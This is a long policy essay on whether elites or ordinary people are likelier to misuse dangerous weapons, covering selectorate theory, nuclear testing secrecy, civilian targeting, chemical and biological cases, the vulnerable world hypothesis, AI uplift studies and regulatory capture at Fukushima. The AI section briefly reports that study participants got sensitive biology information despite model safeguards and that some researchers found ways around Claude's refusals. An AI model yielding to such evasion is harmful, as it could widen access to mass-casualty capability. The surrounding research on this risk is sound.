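Selectorate theory tries to explain where a and c come from. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three colleagues set it out in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), which assumes that leaders want above all to stay in office. The selectorate is everyone with a say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition is the smallest part of the selectorate whose support can keep the leader in power. That may be close to half the voters in a democracy, or a few dozen officers in a military dictatorship.

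A ruler with a small coalition can afford to buy its loyalty. If a war brings in $100 million, he can give 100 generals a million dollars each. An elected leader who divided the same sum among 20 million voters would give each only five dollars, so she does better to spend it on something they can all use. Loyalty also depends on how easily the ruler can replace his supporters. If 10,000 officers would gladly replace the 100 generals, a general who backs a rival can't count on a place in the new coalition, so he has reason to stay loyal even when the country is doing badly.

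In the model, a small coalition raises a, because few people share the gains, and lowers c, because the ruler may keep his job after a public disaster. A large coalition, as in a democracy, raises c. Democratic leaders should therefore have more to lose from defeat and be less willing to start a war.

The evidence for that last step is mixed. *Covenants Without the Sword* (Valentino, Huth and Croco, 2006) cites Hein Goemans's finding that democratic leaders are more likely to lose power after losing a major war, but that leaders of partly repressive regimes are more likely to be exiled or executed. *The political cost of war mobilization in democracies and dictatorships* reports that recent research has found losing a war to be no worse for democratic leaders than for dictators. It argues that the difference may lie instead in mobilising for war, because money for the armed forces often comes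 out of social spending. c can also change during a crisis. A dictator who expects his enemies to kill him anyway has little more to lose and may take a gamble he would once have refused.

### Personal dictators and the bomb

Political scientists have tested part of this reasoning on the decision to seek nuclear weapons. Most earlier studies compared democracies with all other states and found little or no difference. *Making It Personal* (Way and Weeks, 2014) argued that this comparison hid a large difference among dictatorships. In a "personalist" dictatorship, such as Saddam Hussein's Iraq, one man dominates the army, the party and the state. Other dictators have to satisfy a party leadership or a group of officers who could remove them.

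In theory, personalist rulers gain more from nuclear weapons than other rulers do, and bear less of the burden. Such a ruler fears foreign intervention, but a conventional army strong enough to deter it could also overthrow him. A nuclear programme puts this new military power in the hands of scientists, who are much less able to stage a coup. Most of the burden falls on other people, as in North Korea, which spent heavily on its programme in the 1990s while large numbers of its people starved.

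The detailed results are in a draft by Way and Weeks (2012), also titled *Making it Personal*, so the published figures may differ. They examined states year by year from 1946 to 2009. For the years up to 1999, they measured personalism with eight questions, such as whether the leader personally controlled the security forces and whether the ruling party's top committee merely approved his decisions. Historians disagree about the start dates of some nuclear programmes, so they ran the analysis with two lists of dates.

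On one list, states under personalist rule were pursuing nuclear weapons in 7% of years, compared with 2.1% for all other states; on the other, it was 5.4% compared with 2.7%. They estimated that personalist rule multiplied the odds of pursuit by about five on the first list and six on the second, after controlling for military resources, income and the number of neighbouring states, and excluding countries with very small economies. For a state with a 2% chance of pursuing the bomb in a given year under another kind of rule, five times the odds would mean a chance of about 9%.

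Personalist regimes could have a high rate of pursuit because their programmes take longer. Libya spent 33 years seeking a bomb and never built one. Good Authority's *Why some dictators are more likely to get nuclear weapons* (2016) notes that some dictators' programmes failed spectacularly. Way and Weeks therefore also tested how likely a state was to start a programme in a given year if it had not yet done so. In their basic model, the likelihood was about two and a half times as high under personalist rule. This is the fairer measure of what rulers want, but it rests on only 15 or 17 programme starts, and some versions of the estimate were not statistically significant at the usual 5% level (p-values ranged from .023 to .089).

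There are so few starts that classifying one ruler differently can affect the result. They counted Stalin and Mao as personalist but not Ayatollah Khomeini's Iran, which many scholars would include. The result for years of pursuit still held when they left out North Korea, Iran, Iraq and Libya one at a time.

A harder problem is that extreme personalities often create personalist regimes. A man who gets rid of every rival may want the bomb for the same reasons, in which case his character explains both the regime and the pursuit of the bomb, and the lack of constraints explains less. The assumption that personalist rulers suffer little for seeking the bomb is also questionable, because research that Way and Weeks cite found that sanctions destabilise them more than they destabilise other dictators.

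Even if the finding is sound, it supports a narrower claim than the one about elites and citizens. It compares unaccountable rulers with those who answer to someone, which for many dictators means a party committee or a junta. It doesn't show that citizens would have turned the bomb down. Nuclear weapons have often been popular in France, India and Pakistan, and one study by Matthew Kroenig found that democracies were more likely to seek them. Evidence about who seeks a bomb also doesn't show who would use one.

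### Fallout and secrecy

Nuclear testing fits the model more closely, because the state that carried out the tests improved its arsenal while people near the test site were exposed to the fallout. Van Buuren argues that in French Polynesia, as at other test sites, secrecy made it easier for a government to poison thousands of civilians.

| Test site | Tests | Who was exposed | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
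| Marshall Islands (United States) | 67, from 1946 to 1958 | Islanders, especially on Rongelap and Utrik | A $150 million fund from 1986. A tribunal later awarded more than $2 billion, most of which remains unpaid |
| Nevada (United States) | About 100 above ground, from 1951 to 1962 | Soldiers, people downwind and, through milk, children across much of the country | From 1990, $50,000 for people from listed areas who developed certain cancers. The scheme lapsed in 2024, and Congress revived it in 2025 with $100,000 |
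| Semipalatinsk (Soviet Union) | 456, from 1949 to 1989 | Villagers and townspeople in what is now Kazakhstan | Small payments and benefits under a Kazakh law of 1992 |
| French Polynesia (France) | 193, from 1966 to 1996 | Islanders and test-site workers | A law of 2010, under which France at first rejected almost all claims |

The people in charge usually knew more than they told the people at risk. French officials knew that their first nuclear test in Polynesia, in July 1966, had dropped fallout on the inhabited island of Mangareva, but they did not tell the islanders. A military doctor who measured the contamination suggested that it might be necessary to understate the figures to keep the population's trust. In the United States, the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the Nevada tests, assured people living downwind that they were in no danger. It gave Kodak advance notice of tests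 because fallout had been spoiling the company's film, but it gave no such notice to families whose children drank local milk.

The worst American case was a hydrogen-bomb test called Bravo, at Bikini in the Marshall Islands, on 1 March 1954. The bomb's designers did not expect the explosion to be about two and a half times as powerful as they had predicted, but officials knew beforehand that the winds had become less favourable. They went ahead without moving the people of Rongelap, and radioactive ash was falling on them within hours. The Americans took them off the island two days later, enrolled them in a secret medical study, and let them return in 1957, when the island was still contaminated.

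Soviet officials also studied the victims without telling them. After fallout from a 1956 test made hundreds of people ill in the city of Ust-Kamenogorsk, the government opened a clinic in Semipalatinsk to follow the health of people exposed to radiation. It disguised the clinic as a centre for brucellosis, a disease that people catch from livestock.

Officials hid some human experiments even more completely. Between 1945 and 1947, doctors working for the American bomb programme injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium to learn how quickly the body excretes it. Hardly any of the patients knew what was in the injection. The doctors wanted to use the results to protect workers in bomb factories. At the Fernald state school in Massachusetts, scientists gave boys breakfast cereal containing radioactive material, and the letters to parents did not mention radiation. The doses were low, so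 the main wrong was the deception.

In a memorandum of April 1947, the Atomic Energy Commission ordered officials to withhold documents on human experiments that "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits". A presidential advisory committee investigated the experiments in 1994 and 1995, and President Clinton apologised. In 1996 the government agreed to pay $4.8 million over the injections of 12 people, nearly all of whom had died by then. The Fernald boys won a settlement of $1.85 million in 1998. Most people who took part in the government's radiation research received no compensation.

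For the plutonium injections, the memorandum is about the closest thing in the archives to an answer to the counterfactual test. Officials expected citizens to object and kept the experiments secret partly for that reason. In the model's terms, secrecy lowered c, because an official is not held responsible for a harm that nobody knows about.

The tests themselves are a less clear case. Governments had military reasons for some of the secrecy, and a national majority might well have voted for tests that endangered only a distant few. The Marshallese lived under American administration but had no vote in American elections. In 1954 they asked the United Nations to stop the tests, but the tests continued. People downwind of Nevada could vote, but they were few. The large campaigns against testing came when fallout turned up in milk that everyone's children drank. Two democracies and a dictatorship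 chose test sites where the people at risk had little political power, so elections alone did not protect a small or distant population.

### Democracies and enemy civilians

Accountability to voters could make a leader more willing to kill enemy civilians to end a war sooner, if voters punish the leader mainly for the deaths of their own country's soldiers. The strongest evidence for this comes from the political scientist Alexander Downes.

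Downes (2006), in *Desperate Times, Desperate Measures*, examined wars between states from 1816 to 2003 and identified two main reasons why governments attack civilians. Some want to seize and keep territory, and the people living there threaten their control. Others grow desperate in a long and costly war and hope to save their own soldiers and force the enemy to give up. His main example of desperation is Britain's blockade of Germany in the First World War, meant to starve the country into surrender.

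Downes (2007), in *Restraint or Propellant?*, compared democracies with other states in wars from 1900 to 2003. Democracies were significantly more likely to kill more than 50,000 noncombatants. In wars of attrition, where each side tries to wear the other down, they killed about as many civilians as autocracies, and perhaps more. Democracies also did not seem to kill fewer civilians in more recent wars. In his later book, *Targeting Civilians in War*, Downes argues that the United States did not target civilians in the Gulf War of 1991 or the invasion of Iraq in 2003 because it could win quickly without doing so. If he is right, it might target civilians in a war against a stronger enemy.

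These results fit the survey experiments, in which Americans were more willing to bomb an Iranian city when more of their own soldiers were at risk. They also fit *Bear Any Burden?* (Valentino, Huth and Croco 2010). *Bear Any Burden?* argues that accountability puts democratic leaders under strong pressure to reduce loss of life in war, and finds that highly democratic states suffer significantly fewer deaths. Together, these findings suggest that elections protect a country's own people much better than they protect anyone else, though neither proves that voters caused the attacks on civilians.

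In 2006, the same three researchers had disputed the link between democracy and civilian deaths. They studied wars between states over the same period, 1900 to 2003, and found no evidence that democracies intentionally killed more or fewer civilians than other states. States that had signed the Hague or Geneva Conventions did not kill fewer either. Like Downes, they found that long wars, wars of attrition and wars for ambitious aims were the deadliest for civilians.

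Valentino and colleagues could not say exactly why their result for democracies differed from Downes's, but they pointed to three differences in method. In the 2006 study, Downes recorded only whether a state had attacked civilians, so a state that killed 2,000 counted the same as one that killed 500,000, whereas they estimated the number of deaths. He also classified each state's military strategy as one type or another, while they measured how much of the war the state had spent on each. He left out states that he judged unable to kill enemy civilians, but they kept those states and adjusted for military strength, because it is hard to judge objectively which states had the ability.

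Both sides depend on poor data. The historian Strachan observed in *Victims of War* (2008), a review of Downes's book, that nobody knows how many civilians died in the First World War, even to the nearest million. Duck of Minerva's *Tallying Collateral Damage* (2009) describes Downes's method as "not uncontroversial". Few democracies have fought wars large enough to kill 50,000 civilians, so Britain and the United States in the two world wars probably account for much of his result. It is safer to conclude that democracy has not reliably protected enemy civilians than that it makes their deaths more likely.

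The studies also leave out civil wars and massacres of a government's own people, where democracies generally have a better record. Most of the research that Valentino and colleagues cite finds less repression and mass killing in democracies, although one study found no consistent link between regime type and genocide. Selectorate theory predicts this better record at home, because domestic victims, unlike foreign victims, may belong to the coalition that a democratic leader needs.

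In *How precision weapons make civilian suffering the point*, Bales and Mutschler also argue that democracies show more restraint in war. Courts, elections and a free press make civilian deaths politically damaging for a government, they argue, while autocrats can use accurate weapons to punish a population with few consequences for themselves. Their main example is the Saudi and Emirati air campaign in Yemen, which carried out more than 25,000 raids between 2015 and 2022. According to the Yemen Data Project, more than a third hit civilian sites, and another 39% hit targets that nobody could identify. When Saudi and Emirati aircraft flew under American targeting rules in Syria, their strikes focused more on military targets. But the two campaigns also had different enemies and aims, so the American rules may not explain all of the difference.

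Israel's war in Gaza is a difficult case for their argument. They answer that Israel has become less democratic, and that weaker checks on its government may help explain why it accepted so many civilian deaths. That may be right, but it would be more convincing if they had said in advance how far a democracy must decline before its restraint fails. Otherwise any democracy that kills many civilians could be said to be in decline, even though Britain's institutions were not obviously collapsing when it blockaded Germany.

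## How the cost of a weapon decides who can use it

Only governments have exploded nuclear weapons. Some violent private groups have wanted one, and a few have been rich, but none has obtained the enriched uranium or plutonium that a bomb needs. The Manhattan Project cost roughly $2 billion at the time, and more than four-fifths of that went on the plants in Tennessee and Washington State that made this material. Los Alamos, where physicists designed the bombs, took about 4%.

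Pakistan and North Korea later showed that a poor state can build a bomb, but both needed many years and the money, land and protection that a government has. The plants that make the nuclear material are hard to hide, exporting countries restrict the equipment, and international inspectors look for undeclared work. A group could try to steal the material instead. The thefts that police have uncovered involved less material than a bomb requires, but police may have missed others.

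If only governments can get a weapon, only elites can misuse it. The nuclear record therefore can't show that ordinary people would be more careful, because none of them has had the chance to misuse a nuclear weapon. A cheaper weapon would give some of them that chance, but this would be very different from a referendum. In a vote among a thousand people, an attack needs 501 in favour. If each of the thousand has the weapon, the most dangerous of them can attack alone, and surveys of what most people would support are little help in predicting what that person will do.

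### When one person is enough

Suppose that N people can each use a weapon without anyone's help, and that each has a probability q of doing so in a given year. The chance that any one of them holds back is 1 − q. If their choices are independent, the chance that all of them hold back is (1 − q)^N, so the chance that at least one acts is

1 − (1 − q)^N.

The table gives the result when q is 0.001, a figure chosen only for illustration.

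| People who can act alone | Chance that someone acts within a year |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | more than 99.9% |

The people in the bottom row are individually no more dangerous than the one in the top row. There are just more of them.

Requiring two people to agree greatly reduces the risk. If they decide independently, the chance that both want to act in the same year is q², or one in a million. A thousand such pairs would together pose about the same risk as one person acting alone. The United States uses two-person crews to launch its missiles for this reason, although the president can give the order alone.

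Two people in the same organisation seldom decide independently. The chance that both will act is q, the chance that the first decides to, multiplied by the chance that the second then agrees. If q is 0.001 and the second person agrees half the time, the result is 0.0005, which is 500 times the q² that independent decisions would give. Both people may be looking at the same false alarm. A junior officer may defer to a senior one, and the armed forces train launch crews to comply. A plotter can also choose a partner who shares his aims, or lie to a colleague about what the work is for. Two-person rules therefore protect better against one person's impulse than against a shared belief or a conspiracy.

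A shared influence changes the risk differently in a large group. Suppose the thousand people are harmless in nine years out of ten, but in the tenth, during a war or a religious panic, each has a 1% chance of acting. The average q is still 0.001, but the chance of at least one attack in a year falls from 63% to about 10%, averaged over the ten years. The expected number of attacks stays the same, because about ten would come in the bad year.

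### Chemical and biological weapons

Chemical and biological weapons cost far less than nuclear ones, and both governments and small groups have used them. They therefore allow a rough comparison between governments and small groups that nuclear weapons do not.

| Case | Who decided | Secrecy | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halabja, Iraq, March 1988 | Saddam Hussein's government. His cousin Ali Hassan al-Majid ran the campaign against the Kurds | Planned in secret, but foreign journalists reached the town within days | Estimates run from about 3,200 to 5,000 |
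| Ghouta, Syria, August 2013 | Government forces, according to Western governments. Syria's government denied it | Videos spread within hours, but no written order is public | Estimates run from about 300 to more than 1,400 |
| Sverdlovsk, Soviet Union, April 1979 | Party and military leaders ran the biological programme. The release of anthrax was an accident | Officials blamed contaminated meat until 1992 | At least 66 |
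| Tokyo underground, March 1995 | Shoko Asahara, leader of the sect Aum Shinrikyo, and a few senior followers | Most members did not know | 13 in the first years after the attack |
| Anthrax letters, United States, 2001 | One army scientist, according to the FBI | The FBI took almost seven years to identify him | 5 |

The two attacks by governments killed far more people than the sect or the letter-writer did. At Halabja, Iraq's government had factories, trained crews and aircraft, and nobody inside the country could stop it. The victims were Iraq's own citizens, most of them Kurdish civilians. In Syria, United Nations inspectors confirmed that someone had used a nerve agent at Ghouta, but had no mandate to say who. The government then joined the treaty banning chemical weapons and gave up the stocks it declared, yet international investigators blamed it for several later attacks. These five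 notorious cases aren't a representative sample, so they can't establish how often governments or private actors use such weapons.

The decisions around the Sverdlovsk accident count as misuse, though the accident itself does not. The Soviet Union had signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly expanded its programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. Its leaders put one of the military plants in a city of more than a million. When people began to die, officials hid the cause even from the doctors treating them. Citizens could not have objected to the programme, because the government denied that it existed.

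Aum Shinrikyo shows that not everyone who wants a weapon should be counted among the N people who can use it. The sect had thousands of members, a lot of money, trained scientists and its own chemical plant. It reportedly looked for uranium on a sheep station it had bought in Australia, without success. Its attempted biological attacks hurt nobody. The Tokyo attack injured thousands of people but killed far fewer than Asahara evidently intended. The sect also shows that needing several people to carry out an attack offers little protection, since Asahara had spent years choosing followers who would obey him.

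The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters came from Bruce Ivins, who worked at the army's own biodefence laboratory. He killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, and in 2011 a National Academy of Sciences panel found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax had come from. If the FBI was right, he does not fit neatly among either elites or ordinary citizens. He had no authority over policy, but the government had given him training and access that ordinary citizens lack. A state that expands its research on dangerous agents, even for defence, increases the number of insiders who could carry out such an attack.

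### Nixon gives up biological weapons

On 25 November 1969, President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would end its offensive biological weapons programme. He did not need a vote in Congress. The National Security Council had started a review of chemical and biological policy that May, and the military chiefs, science advisers and State Department all contributed. The memorandum that opened the review appears in Meselson Archive's *Nixon Biological Weapons Decision*. The decision is a clear case of an elite choosing restraint with a weapon that the country already had.

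Citizens had some influence on Nixon's decision to renounce the US offensive biological weapons program. Chemical and biological weapons had become a public controversy, partly because a nerve-gas test in Utah in 1968 went wrong and killed about 3,000 sheep. *Biological warfare*, a book review in Issues in Science and Technology, doubts that the sheep deaths explain much of the decision, because the agent was chemical. That objection is not decisive, since the policy review Nixon ordered covered both kinds of weapon. Virtual Biosecurity Center's *President Nixon’s Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program* (2013) attributes the decision to international, domestic, bureaucratic and personal factors.

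The book review favours an explanation based on cost. American defence planners feared that poorer hostile countries would acquire biological weapons as a "poor man's atomic bomb". A country with a large and expensive nuclear arsenal loses part of its advantage if others can threaten mass killing cheaply, so it has good reason to discourage the cheap weapon. This motive would not have led the same officials to give up nuclear weapons, and it did not restrain Moscow. Within a few years, one small group had publicly renounced biological weapons while another was secretly building more. Both countries were ruled by an elite, so elite rule can't explain the difference.

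### Bostrom's vulnerable world

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has taken the problem of cheap weapons to its extreme. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but the urn may contain a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His "Vulnerable World Hypothesis" is that at some level of technology, civilisation will almost certainly be devastated unless it has far stronger preventive policing or global government than it has now. *Civilizational vulnerabilities* summarises his definition of devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

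The hypothesis assumes that the world remains in what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop an individual or small group from breaking the law, even in ways that more than 99% of people strongly oppose. States also can't reliably solve problems that need every country to cooperate. People's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation if they could.

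Bostrom's best-known example is "easy nukes", an imaginary history in which anyone could make a nuclear explosive from common materials. In the formula, N would rise from a few heads of government to billions of people. If eight billion people could act and each had only a one-in-a-billion chance of doing so in a year, the chance of at least one explosion would be above 99.9%. His hypothesis also covers worlds in which the danger comes from those in power. In one, a state can destroy its rivals without fear of retaliation, and so is tempted to strike first.

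In Aeon's *None of our technologies has managed to destroy humanity yet*, Bostrom and Matthew van der Merwe call the vulnerable world hypothesis an open question, though they think it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The economist Robin Hanson is more sceptical, writing in his blog post *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that he has yet to see a data series showing that small groups are becoming able to do more damage, whether with bombs, germs or computer hacking. *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* objects that few people want to cause a global catastrophe. That is surely right, and it means that the chance of any one person causing a catastrophe is very small. But the total risk also depends on how many people are able to cause one. If a million people are able to, a one-in-ten-million chance per person each year still produces a yearly risk of almost 10%.

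The most controversial remedy Bostrom discusses is constant surveillance of everyone by authorities who could step in before an attack. He recognises that this could help a tyrant. The objection deserves more weight than a passing caution, because such a system would take power from the many and give it to the few who control the cameras. They could use it against critics and rivals, and a ruler whom nobody can remove has less to lose from a reckless gamble. The formula includes only the attacks that surveillance would prevent and omits what the people running it might do. Giving the government more policing power would have protected nobody at Halabja or Ghouta. Constant monitoring might also radicalise some otherwise harmless people, and so raise q.

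This objection is much weaker against narrower controls. Governments have kept nuclear weapons out of private hands for eighty years, mainly by guarding materials and monitoring a limited number of plants and suppliers. These controls would not work for a weapon made from common kitchen items, but no such weapon of mass destruction is known to exist.

### Does AI let more people in?

AI could increase N by supplying expertise most people lack. Researchers use the term "uplift" for the help a person gets from AI beyond what the internet already offers. Most of the evidence concerns biology and large language models, the systems behind chatbots.

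AI's effect is large when the work is done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with access to AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four problem sets that experts had also been tested on. The models often did better alone than with a novice's help. Almost 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. The gain in accuracy does not imply a proportional increase in the number of people who could build a weapon.

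Writing a complete plan seems to be harder. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) tested an unreleased model on 527 non-experts, who drew up hypothetical attack plans for specialists to grade. The model did not materially improve chemical, biological or nuclear plans. It did materially improve radiological plans, which involve spreading radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, but no longer did so when the developer retested it with added safeguards. Most of the researchers worked at Amazon, which was assessing its own model, and nobody tried to carry out the plans.

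The best evidence from a real laboratory comes from a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the summer of 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience worked in a fully equipped laboratory for eight weeks. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading AI models of the time, with some safety filters switched off. The participants worked on harmless tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence.

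Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference is far too small to distinguish from chance. People with AI got further through most of the intermediate steps, and a later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, which includes no effect. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

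The trial is better evidence against a very large effect than against a moderate one. Its designers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. Because so few people in either group did, a trial of this size would have detected a doubling of the odds of success only about a third of the time. In *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, Active Site, which ran the trial, claims only "some confidence" that there was no large effect. The researchers also supplied the laboratory and the materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that the research organisation RAND wants both screening for dangerous ingredients by suppliers and limits on access to AI models, because no single safeguard is enough.

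Other laboratory results are more worrying but harder to check. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* summarises two years of tests by the British government's AI Security Institute. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, the institute found that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a workable procedure for recreating a virus. Its internal studies also found that novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with AI's help. These findings do not flatly contradict the trial by Hong and colleagues, because writing a procedure is easier than carrying one out. The novices' success in the laboratory also doesn't show how much AI helped unless we know how many would have succeeded without it.

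A reanalysis published in November 2026 makes the trial's result less reassuring. For *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans read the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. In one of the core tasks, 56 people in the AI group had seemed to pass a planning step that needed only a computer, and 12 of them later succeeded at the bench, which suggested that practical skill was the main obstacle. But the notebooks showed that only 29 had used a plan that could have worked. The others had often failed at planning because the models gave them bad advice. Among the 29, 41% succeeded at the bench, about twice the rate among all 56. They may have been the more capable participants, so better advice might not have helped the others as much. Still, Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes.

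Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, also argue that inexperience is a weak safeguard, because the simplest forms of misuse need only basic laboratory skills. The trial gives this some support, since more than half of the novices without AI managed one task that experts had expected to be difficult.

No full laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models appears to have been published. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small comparison of two recent models, but the novices only wrote plans and the result was not statistically significant. Reflection, an AI developer, says its own laboratory trials are at an early stage. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, calls the laboratory evidence mixed and suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more than complete novices,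 because they can ask better questions and spot wrong answers.

If so, AI may for now do more to increase the abilities of people who already have access than to give others access. Filippa Lentzos of King's College London says that AI amplifies existing expertise, according to Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase*, a Romanian summary of reporting by *The Guardian*. The experts quoted there see organisations that already have laboratories and specialists as the more immediate risk. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic reported five cases in which researchers had tried to use its chatbot, Claude, for potentially dangerous work on viruses or toxins. Some of them had found ways around the system's refusals. But legitimate laboratories do similar experiments to prepare for pandemics, so the requests alone do not show whether a researcher was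 planning a weapon or a vaccine.

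## Regulators, industry and the Fukushima accident

The people who run a nuclear power station can put their neighbours in serious danger by postponing expensive repairs or keeping quiet about a risk, even though they have nothing to gain from a disaster. Governments appoint regulators to prevent this. In Japan, the regulators failed to do so before the accident at the Fukushima Daiichi power station in March 2011. A parliamentary inquiry blamed regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it should supervise.

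### How a regulator comes to serve an industry

Regulatory capture can happen without bribes, and it often begins when a government makes one ministry responsible for both promoting and regulating an industry. Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry promoted nuclear power, and from 2001 it also housed the main safety regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA). A NISA official who ordered a reactor to close for repairs would be working against colleagues in the same ministry.

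The company that runs a reactor knows far more about it than the regulator. A regulator with few experts of its own has to ask the company whether a new rule is necessary and how much it would cost. In Japan, officials rotated between promoting industry and regulating it, and some retired to well-paid posts at power companies. Officials who hoped for such a post had a reason not to antagonize those companies. If regulators and companies then keep their discussions private, residents, journalists and independent scientists can't tell that anything is wrong.

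These people can put others at risk without wishing anyone harm. Suppose a plant has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of being flooded by a tsunami. An official who stays in the job for three years has about a 0.3% chance of seeing a flood, so an official who postpones an expensive sea wall will almost always seem to have been right. The people who live beside the plant bear most of the risk, and someone who lives there for 40 years faces about a 4% chance of a flood.

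### What TEPCO and its regulators knew

The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) ran Fukushima Daiichi, where four of the six reactors stood about 10 metres above the sea. On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9.0 earthquake cut the plant's outside power lines. A tsunami then flooded the site to a depth of several metres and wrecked most of the emergency generators and switchboards. Without electricity the crews couldn't keep the fuel cool, and three reactors melted down. About 150,000 people had to leave their homes. Nobody died of acute radiation exposure, but 60 patients from hospitals and nursing homes died that month from complications of the evacuation.

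Japan's parliament responded by creating NAIIC, the first independent commission of inquiry in its history, with power to obtain documents. Its ten members held more than 900 hours of hearings and interviews with 1,167 people. They published their findings in *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (2012). The table lists the main warnings. The 2008 calculation became central evidence in later court cases.

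| When | What TEPCO or the regulators knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| From 2006 | A tsunami that reached the level of the site could cut off all electricity. One higher than the official estimate could disable the seawater pumps and damage the reactor cores | TEPCO took no protective steps, and NISA gave no specific instructions |
| 2006 to 2009 | Under new earthquake guidelines, the old reactors needed many reinforcements | TEPCO moved its own deadline for the checks from June 2009 to January 2016. It had reinforced none of the three oldest reactors by March 2011 |
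| 2008 | TEPCO's engineers calculated, from a government earthquake forecast, that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres | A senior executive asked for further study by a civil engineering society |
| 2010 | Regulators were moving towards compulsory measures against severe accidents | The power companies lobbied them to slow down |

In the commission's clearest example of capture, regulators told the companies that they need not prepare for a total loss of power because it was improbable, and then asked the companies to write a report explaining why. NISA ignored several requests for the evidence, and the commission got it only by using parliament's legal powers. Yotaro Hatamura, who chaired a separate government inquiry, told PBS he had the impression that nobody at TEPCO gave the danger further thought once officials had dismissed it.

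According to NAIIC, the companies opposed new rules because they didn't want to rebuild existing reactors and feared that admitting a weakness would help people who sued them. At its central risk meetings, TEPCO discussed lost public trust and lower output, but it never listed a severe accident among the risks. The company explained that the department that ran the plants was responsible for safety.

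The commission called the accident "manmade" because its direct causes had been foreseeable and because TEPCO, the regulators and the government had colluded instead of acting on them. It blamed the way these organisations worked more than the incompetence of any individual. *Lessons From Fukushima*, a comparison of four inquiries, finds that they mostly agree about weak oversight and poor preparation, although TEPCO's own inquiry differs on some points. Japan's new regulator later examined the commission's suspicion that the earthquake had damaged a reactor before the water arrived, and in 2014 it blamed the tsunami instead.

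The years of delay were much closer to misuse than the tsunami was, because TEPCO and NISA knew of a serious danger to people who had no chance to accept or refuse it. How close depends on how likely they thought a great tsunami was, and TEPCO's managers maintained that the 2008 figure was too uncertain to act on.

### The chairman blames Japanese culture

In his foreword, the commission's chairman, the doctor Kiyoshi Kurokawa, called the accident a disaster "Made in Japan". He traced it to "reflexive obedience", reluctance to question authority and other habits that he said existed across the country. He thought the result might well have been the same if other Japanese people had held the same posts. If he was right, replacing one elite with another, or with ordinary citizens, might have changed little.

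*Scientific American* called the foreword "curiously abstract". In the *Financial Times*, the political scientist Gerald Curtis called blaming culture a cop-out, because if culture explains what people did, nobody has to take responsibility. The phrase "Made in Japan" appeared only in the English edition, although NAIIC (2012) treats the Japanese text as official.

Japan's national culture can't explain why other Japanese plants did better. The Onagawa power station was closer to the earthquake's centre than Fukushima Daiichi, but its reactors shut down safely. Decades earlier, an engineer at its owner, Tohoku Electric, had insisted on a site nearly 15 metres above the sea. The failings weren't confined to Japan, and INPO (2012), the American nuclear industry's safety body, concluded that the wider commercial industry was also unprepared for such extreme conditions.

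Kurokawa's thought experiment also differs from the counterfactual test because he imagined other people in the same posts, with the same employers, incentives and secrecy. They might well have behaved in the same way, but we can infer little from that about what the plant's neighbours would have decided if they had seen TEPCO's files. Kurokawa later stressed institutions, saying on his website that the biggest problem is a parliament too weak to keep the bureaucracy in check.

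Deference may still have made capture easier. The *10-year Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident*, by the private think tank Asia Pacific Initiative, revisits the "safety myth" from the group's first inquiry. On this account, the public treated talk of a nuclear disaster as taboo, but the taboo rested on the interests of the companies, officials and academics who promoted nuclear power. This explanation is more convincing than culture alone because it identifies who benefited from the silence.

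### Would a more demanding public have helped?

In a 2009 government survey, about 60% of respondents favoured expanding nuclear power, although more than half also felt uneasy about it. A national vote before the accident would probably have approved nuclear power. But the public had heard repeatedly that the plants were safe, and NISA had published nothing about its tsunami evaluations. If the 15.7-metre estimate had been published, a vote on whether to run Fukushima Daiichi without further protection might have gone differently. Nearby residents might have hesitated to oppose the plant because many depended on it for work, but they could have asked for a sea wall or waterproof generators without asking for closure.

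Officials acted as if information would have made a difference. In 2006 the Nuclear Safety Commission, a second regulatory body, began revising its emergency guidelines to meet new international standards. NAIIC found that the commission feared this would alarm residents who had been told for years that nuclear power was safe, and might also make them worry about a project to use plutonium fuel. The commission did not adopt the substance of the new standards. Fear of public opinion could have led officials to be more careful, but it made them more secretive.

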